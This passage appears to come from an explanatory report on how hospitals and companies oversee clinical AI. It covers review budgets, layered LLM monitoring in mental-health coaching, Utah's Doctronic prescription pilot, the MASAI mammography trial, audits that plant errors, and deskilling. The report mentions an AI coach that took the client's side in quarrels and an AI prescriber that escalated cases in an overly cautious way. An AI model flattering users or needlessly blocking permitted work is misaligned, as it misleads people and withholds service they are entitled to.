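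Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These figures alone don't show the denials were wrong, because CMS chose services it considered prone to waste. Hanson adds that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Neither EFF nor Hanson reports how long the clinicians spend on each denial or how often they reverse the AI, so outsiders can't tell whether this review is more thorough than Cigna's.

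WISeR was still running in early December 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A temporary funding law expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the programme.

### Ways to spend six hours

The hospital with 400 recommendations and one physician has several options besides hurrying, and it can combine them.

| Option | How it works | What it assumes |
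|---|---|---|
| Review everything | A physician approves each recommendation | Enough physicians, who stay attentive |
| Review by risk | A physician reviews the recommendations most likely to be wrong or to cause serious harm | A risk score that picks out the right cases |
| Random sampling | A physician reviews a random share | Errors in the unreviewed cases are rare or mild enough to accept |
| Rule checks first | Ordinary software stops known errors before a physician looks | Errors that a rule can describe, and current, coded data |
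| Supervisory review | The AI acts, and people watch and intervene | Someone notices an error in time to undo it |

To compare the first three, suppose the illustrative reviewer from earlier, who catches 60% of errors and spoils 4% of sound recommendations, spends two minutes on each case. Assume that 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and that an undiscovered error is equally likely to turn up in any second of searching. The catch rate after *t* minutes is then 1 − 0.4^(*t*/2), or 34% at 54 seconds. For review by risk, assume that errors are four times as common among the 180 recommendations the software selects as among the rest. Those 180 would contain about 15 of the 20 errors.

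| Plan | Hours | Errors caught | Sound advice spoiled | Wrong treatments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 400, two minutes each | 13.3 | 12 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| All 400, 54 seconds each | 6 | 6.8 | 15.2 | 28.4 |
| 180 at random, two minutes each | 6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 21.4 |
| 180 riskiest, two minutes each | 6 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 17.4 |

Only the last plan leaves fewer wrong treatments than no review. The error rate is 5% across all 400 recommendations, below this reviewer's break-even point of 6.25%, but 8.5% among the 180 riskiest. A good risk score can therefore make review worthwhile even when an AI's overall error rate is too low for review to help without one.

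The figures for the 54-second review are based on the assumption that a hurried physician wrongly overrides as much sound advice as a careful one. A physician who approved almost everything would wrongly override less of it but also catch fewer errors, so the result would be closer to that of no review.

Reviewing every case for one minute catches slightly more errors than reviewing 180 random cases for two minutes, because the first minute of searching finds more than the second. That changes if the physician needs 30 seconds to open each case and read the basics. If a two-minute review still catches 60% of errors, the one-minute reviews would catch only about 4.3 errors. Hospitals with slow record systems therefore lose more by having physicians review more cases for less time each.

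Rule checks take no physician time unless they raise an alarm. For example, a rule could hold an apixaban order if the recorded weight is more than six months old. If such rules stopped 8 of the 20 errors, the other 12 would be spread among 392 recommendations, an error rate of 3.1%, and the physician would gain even less from reviewing all of them. PXDX was also a rule check, and its list didn't account for patients who had a good reason to get an unlisted test. When a rule can't recognise exceptions, any mismatch should go to someone who has time to review the case.

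Random sampling is mainly used to measure how often the AI is wrong, including in cases that the risk score marked as safe. A hospital that reviewed only by risk would never learn which errors the score misses. Random sampling does not help the patients outside the sample.

### 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, offers an AI coach for use between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over about ten months without a clinician approving each reply. They argue that reviewing every output fails at scale and may make care less safe.

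Their system has three layers. Before release, psychologists limit what the coach may do and test it on simulated clients. One such client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more of a prescribed drug than the doctor ordered. During each conversation, a second LLM monitors for danger. If it detects a serious risk, such as active suicidal thoughts, it pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. Afterwards, another LLM scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection. They prioritize safety events, read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and include a random sample of the rest.

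Clinicians found conversations poor about four times as often when the automated scorer had flagged them as poor as when it hadn't. The table above uses this ratio, but the number of poor conversations missed also depends on how many are flagged. With the table's 5% error rate, flagging 45% of cases would capture about 77% of the errors, but flagging 10% would capture only 31%. Scult and colleagues say only that their flags captured "a substantial proportion" of the problems.

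Reading a selection led to improvements. Clinicians noticed that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis lines unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the system's threshold. Clinicians also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels with other people, partly because it remembered so much of the conversation. The company shortened that memory, and the automated scores for this problem improved. A reviewer who approved one reply at a time might have missed the side-taking, since each reply could seem merely supportive.

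The claim that reviewing everything fails has weaker support, because Grow Therapy did not try it. Scult and colleagues cite Norman Mackworth's mid-century experiments, in which people watching for rare signals became less reliable within half an hour. But Mackworth's signals, such as a double jump of a clock hand, lasted only a moment, whereas a clinician can reread a conversation.

The workload isn't obviously impossible either. The company had about 1,160 conversations a day. Six or seven reviewers working six hours a day could read them all at two minutes each, but a more realistic ten minutes each would require about 32 reviewers. That would be expensive, but the greater obstacle is that a client in distress can't wait for someone to approve each reply. The chatbot Mo avoids part of this problem by showing the patient its reply first and having a general practitioner rate it within 15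 minutes.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They do not compare clients' outcomes under different kinds of review, and they do not report how many crises the safety system missed. The coach is also not allowed to diagnose, recommend medication or change a treatment plan, so the results give little reason to trust an AI that prescribes.

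### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic's AI prescribes, but only to renew drugs that a clinician has already chosen. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check its work in three phases: every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, every decision after the fact for the next 1,000, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check.

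The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its lists of benchmarks set no passing score. The number of patients determines when a phase ends. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If they also found none in the next 1,000, that limit would fall to 0.24%, but some of those patients might have taken the wrong drug before a physician reviewed their cases.

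Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed the other 9%, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Because the second physician saw only the disagreements, this step could only raise the agreement rate, as with the second review of Watson's breast cancer cases. A fairer test would also give the second physician some renewals that the first had approved.

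The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This suggests that the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion, but physicians who see the same incomplete record can agree and all be wrong. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

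The pilot also tests whether an AI can pass difficult cases to a person. Doctronic's system escalated 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. If the system escalated 28% of 400 daily requests, it would produce 112 escalations and 288 recommended renewals. At two minutes per case, the escalations would take 3.7 hours. A physician with six hours could then check 68 of the renewals, or 24%, which is well above the agreement's 5% to 10%. Escalated cases probably take longer than two minutes, though, which would leave time to check fewer renewals.

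Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save time, but the AI would then approve cases it had previously left to physicians, and their earlier agreement with it would be weak evidence about those cases. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned more broadly that a company may significantly change an accepted system without the same scrutiny it received at the start.

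Patients have usually taken a drug before renewing it, so renewals look like good candidates for lighter review. However, Alan Smith, the physician who heads Utah's licensing board, says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. The list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a bleeding ulcer. Utah has removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, thinks the AI has been too cautious so far.

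Monthly sampling works poorly for such drugs because a patient could finish a 30-day supply before a physician reviewed the renewal, and nine out of ten renewals would get no review. Pharmacists can still refer any AI renewal to a physician, and patients can ask for a referral, but both may be unaware that the ulcer matters. The state could keep case-by-case review for blood thinners and sample the renewals of safer drugs.

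In July, Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon, but a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November. The pilot has therefore not yet tested whether reducing review is safe.

### From two radiologists to one

The Swedish MASAI trial tested reduced human review in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to a process in which an AI first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers in the images.

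ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers detected with AI. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, screening with AI took about 1.1.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Doctors find them even if both the AI and the radiologist thought the mammogram was normal, so they reveal errors that agreement rates can't.

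| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, and the upper limit is just below that. The detection rate was significantly higher, statistically, and false alarms did not increase. The trial provides much stronger evidence than Doctronic or Grow Therapy because it randomly assigned women to two levels of review and then followed them to see who developed cancer.

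MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing which mammograms needed a second reader and how much from helping radiologists find cancers. A hospital that copied only the selection method might get a worse result. The trial also depended on a risk score that worked for mammograms, whereas AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses did not predict whether they were right.

Every woman in the trial still had at least one radiologist read her mammogram. MASAI therefore supports going from two reviewers to one in most cases, but it did not test going from one to none, which most plans to reduce treatment review would do. A hospital that copied MASAI for treatment plans would have one physician review all of them and a second review perhaps the riskiest tenth. For 400 recommendations a day at two minutes per review, that would take 14.7 hours of physician time a day.

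## Auditing the review once it is running

A hospital needs to know whether its reviewers are catching the AI's errors. The easiest figure to get is the acceptance rate, because the software records every approval. For example, two hospitals might each review 1,000 recommendations and accept 970, a rate of 97%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the AI | 20 | 150 |
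| Overrides that correct an error | 18 | 25 |
| Overrides that spoil sound advice | 12 | 5 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 2 | 125 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 17% |
| Wrong treatments after review | 14 | 130 |

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking the AI's recommendations carefully. A hospital with an excellent AI and careful reviewers can have the same rate as one with a poor AI and reviewers who approve almost everything. A change in the rate is also ambiguous, since a rise from 90% to 97% could mean that the developer improved the model or that the reviewers stopped reading the recommendations.

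### What to measure instead

| Measure | How the hospital gets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Re-review of past cases, and planted errors | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| False override rate | Re-review of overridden cases | The auditor may not know what the reviewer learned from the patient |
| Time per case | Software logs | An open screen doesn't prove that anyone read it |
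| Reasons for overrides | The reviewer's notes | Busy reviewers may enter whichever reason is quickest |
| Patient outcomes | Records of bleeding, readmissions and deaths | They take months to appear and depend on much besides the review |

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can work. In handover, people take over when the AI fails. In error detection, they identify its mistakes and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either alone. The catch rate measures error detection, but a hospital that claims synergy also needs the false override rate and the AI's results without review.

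Time per case is mainly useful for detecting reviews that are too quick to be adequate. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was strong evidence that its doctors weren't reading the files, but an average of two minutes wouldn't prove that they were. The variation in times is more informative, because a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on every patient, whether a healthy 50-year-old or an 82-year-old taking 12 drugs, probably isn't looking harder at the difficult cases.

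Patient outcomes matter most, but few developers have measured them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, whatever its purpose. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. One hospital is unlikely to detect an effect on outcomes by itself, since even the Kenyan trial, with more than 9,000 patients, could not show a clear one. The hospital can still use outcomes to find cases to examine, for example by checking the AI's recommendation and the human review of it for every patient on a blood thinner who has a major bleed.

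Published work on monitoring concentrates on the AI, but a hospital cannot judge its reviewers from the AI's accuracy alone. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that the most common measures were standard ones such as sensitivity and specificity, and found few arguments for choosing them. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations.

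Other projects measure what is convenient. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a trial of AI scribes, software that drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation. The trial covered 8,527 consultations and measured burnout and time spent on documentation, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

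To estimate the catch rate from real cases, a second clinician has to examine some recommendations the reviewer accepted and some the reviewer overrode.

Suppose reviewers accept 9,700 of 10,000 recommendations and override 300. An auditor re-reviews 300 accepted cases and 100 overridden ones, both chosen at random. (The results are illustrative.)

| Sample | What the auditor finds | Estimate for all 10,000 |
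|---|---|---|
| 300 accepted | 6 were wrong | 194 missed errors |
| 100 overridden | 40 corrected an error | 120 catches |
| | 50 replaced sound advice with something worse | 150 false overrides |
| | 10 replaced one good treatment with another | 30 harmless changes |

The reviewers caught 120 of about 314 errors (38%), but they also changed 150 of about 9,686 correct recommendations (1.5%) to wrong ones. About 314 patients would have received the wrong treatment without review, compared with about 344 with it, so on these estimates the review is doing slightly more harm than good.

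The estimates are rough because the auditor found only six missed errors. The true share of wrong recommendations among the accepted cases could be from 0.9% to 4.3%, which puts the catch rate between about 22% and 57%. Allowing for chance in the sample of overrides would widen the catch-rate range further. The lower the catch rate, the more errors the AI is making. Re-reviewing more accepted cases would narrow the range, but it takes a lot of work to find a few errors.

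To limit automation bias, the auditor should choose a treatment before seeing what the AI and the reviewer chose. But the auditor needs any facts the reviewer learned from the patient. An auditor who saw only the original record of the 82-year-old woman on apixaban would read that she weighed 66 kg and mark the reviewer's correct override as a mistake. If the reviewer had not noticed that this weight was out of date, the auditor would probably miss it too, so someone should also check the important facts with the patient in a few cases.

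Hospitals often start an audit with cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed, because these are easy to find. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* presents a checklist for Britain's National Health Service, based partly on a study of disagreements between clinicians and an AI that detects fractures. Such a study, like Doctronic's analysis of disagreements, can't detect errors that the clinician and the AI share.

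Scult and colleagues advise mental health professionals to ask how often people review an AI's conversations, how they choose which ones, and what happens when they find a problem. They also count growing agreement between automated scores and human reviewers as evidence that a company is learning from its reviews. Agreement could instead grow because the reviewers have begun to copy the scores, so a company should hide the scores until the reviewers have given their own.

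### Planting errors

The auditor in the example had to re-review 300 accepted cases to find six errors. A hospital can learn more with less work by adding wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also measure false overrides by adding recommendations that a panel has agreed are sound.

Airports have used a version of this method for more than two decades. Software known as threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. Once the screener responds, the software reveals that the item was false. If the screener misses it, nobody is in danger, because the bag never contained a bomb. A planted prescription that a physician misses could become a real prescription, so a hospital needs safeguards that an airport doesn't:

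- **Invented patients.** No real patient should be waiting for the answer to a test case.
- **Two separate blocks.** The prescribing software refuses to send any order that carries a hidden test marker, and the pharmacy's system rejects the invented patient's number. Staff try out both before planting the first error.
- **Immediate disclosure.** The screen identifies the test as soon as the reviewer decides, so that nobody spends the afternoon trying to phone the patient.
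- **A clinician in charge.** One person can see every planted case and stop the audit.
- **Clean records.** Staff remove the test cases from bills, statistics and any data that the developer uses to train the AI.

The hospital should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. It should also staff for the extra cases. If it stopped planting errors whenever the queue was long, it would miss the days when reviewers are probably most careless.

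Planted errors test only whether reviewers notice problems visible in the record, such as a weight recorded 14 months earlier, because nobody can examine an invented patient. The experiments with written cases have the same limitation.

The result also depends on which errors the hospital plants. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong doses and 30% of omissions. An audit with equal numbers of each would show a catch rate of 55%. But if four in five of the AI's real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong doses, reviewers catch only 40% of the real errors. The hospital should therefore plant copies of errors the AI has actually made, report each type separately and weight the results by how often each type occurs.

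Planting errors can also change how reviewers behave. In a 2005 laboratory experiment that imitated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an AI makes 20 errors in 400 recommendations a day, planting one more barely changes how often reviewers see an error. But if it makes one serious error every few days, planting one a day would make serious errors several times as common, and reviewers might become more alert. That would be good for patients while the planting continued, but the measured catch rate would overstate how many errors reviewers would catch after it stopped.

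### Thirty out of fifty

Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30, a catch rate of 60%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of planted errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

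For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, this is 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%.

Even such a wide range can settle whether review is worthwhile, depending on the false override rate. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the break-even condition requires a catch rate of more than 19 times the false override rate. With false overrides at 2%, the catch rate has to be above 38%, and the whole range is. At 4% it has to be above 76%, so the review is almost certainly adding errors. At 3% the threshold is 57%, and the hospital needs a larger audit. (This treats the AI's error rate and the false override rate as known, although the hospital has to estimate them too.)

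The audit is much less informative about individual reviewers. If ten physicians each received five planted errors, one who caught three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. If a hospital ranked or disciplined its physicians on these scores, its decisions would mostly reflect luck.

Telling whether the catch rate is falling also takes many errors. The table shows how many the hospital would need for an 80% chance of detecting a decline between two audits at the usual 5% significance level.

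| Fall in the catch rate | Errors needed in each audit | Errors needed beyond the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 42 | 42 |
| 60% to 40% | 97 | 144 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 726 |

To detect a fall to 40%, for example, the hospital would plant 47 more errors now, bringing the first audit to 97, and another 97 later. If it left the first audit at 50 errors, it would need more than 800 in the second to detect the same fall.

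At one planted error per working day, 97 errors would take four or five months and 388 about a year and a half. By then the reviewers, the AI and the guideline may all have changed. Hospitals that use the same AI and review screen could pool their results, though a good average might hide one hospital where review had stopped working.

### When to check again

Some events should prompt a new check without waiting for the next planned audit.

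| What happened | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline changed | The AI and the reviewers may both follow the old edition | Plant recommendations that were right under the old edition and are wrong now |
| The developer changed the model | The new model may make errors that reviewers haven't learned to expect | Repeat the silent testing, then re-review a new sample |
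| The hospital began using the AI for a new patient group | Neither the AI nor the reviewers have a record with these patients | Sample the new group separately |
| Someone was harmed, or nearly harmed | Other patients may have received the same wrong advice | Look for every similar case, then plant the same kind of error |

A new group of patients needs its own sample because a general sample would include very few of them. If pregnant patients make up 2% of cases, a random sample of 300 would contain about six.

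An AI's results can also change even if the model stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes such changes to shifts in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and the data that other systems supply. For example, a laboratory might start reporting creatinine in micromoles per litre, and an AI built for milligrams per decilitre would misread patients' kidney function. Changes to the review also matter, including new reviewers, a longer queue or a redesigned screen.

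Someone has to be responsible for noticing all this. *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* recommends that hospitals assign responsibility for investigating incidents and for retesting after updates. In Gaube and colleagues' brain-scan example, a senior radiologist audits decisions while a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the AI. They also describe a compliance officer who can order retraining based on patients' reports. Whoever has the job needs authority to suspend the AI, or an error may keep reaching patients while the hospital spends weeks investigating it.

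### Twelve deployments without a reported mechanism

Few published accounts describe audits of this kind. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI once it was in use. The review team responded with a six-point checklist that covers design through maintenance.

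Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which is stronger than the finding supports. A hospital may monitor its AI but not mention this in a paper about how it built the system. Yesil's article doesn't give the review's title or authors, so readers can't easily check how the researchers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. Even if the 12 were a random sample of published deployments, finding no mechanism reported in any of them would be consistent with up to about 22% of deployments reporting one.

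A separate review of published guidance suggests one reason for the gap. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing, testing or reporting on decision support. Of these, 23 made recommendations about involving clinicians, but none suggested involving them in monitoring after release. None of the reporting guidelines required expert clinical input at any stage. A team could therefore follow the guidance without setting up continuing oversight by clinicians, or could set it up without reporting it.

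Continuous auditing is possible. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes a system that combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback during use, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The paper says that working examples are rare and that, as far as its authors know, no one had demonstrated all of these together before.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

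If an audit finds that the catch rate is falling although the AI, the guideline and the workload haven't changed, one possible cause is that reviewers have lost skill by relying on the AI. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

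They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

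The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long each inspection took.

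The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Randomised trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. In the Polish centres, the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

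The fall also depended heavily on a few people. Among the five women in the study, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Still, detection fell in all four centres, and the study is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever clinicians start using AI.

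### Trainees, and practice without AI

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

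| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For these doctors, the adjusted odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the period of AI use as before it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The lower limits correspond to a drop of about 5 percentage points in each group, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

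The evidence on trainees is especially thin. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They also had well over a year to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden any harm from the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees with AI had a detection rate 13 points higher than those without it, but that result doesn't show how well they perform once the AI is removed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls another colonoscopy study a "reassuring signal". According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline in that study, but the study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could again explain the result.

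The two main studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of knowledge, especially since three months is a short time to forget 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated without it.

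Neither study tested an obvious remedy, regular practice without AI. The Polish results are discouraging because the doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, alternating days were not enough to prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order.

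Treatment review may be different, because finding a polyp is a visual search, while noticing a wrong drug requires knowing the guideline. None of these studies tested that. A hospital could test it by having each physician write a few treatment plans a week without seeing the AI's recommendation. The physicians would get some practice, and the hospital could score the plans against the guideline. If the plans stay as good while the catch rate falls, the physicians are probably paying less attention, and a shorter queue might help. If both get worse, the physicians may be losing skill, and they will need training as well as more time.
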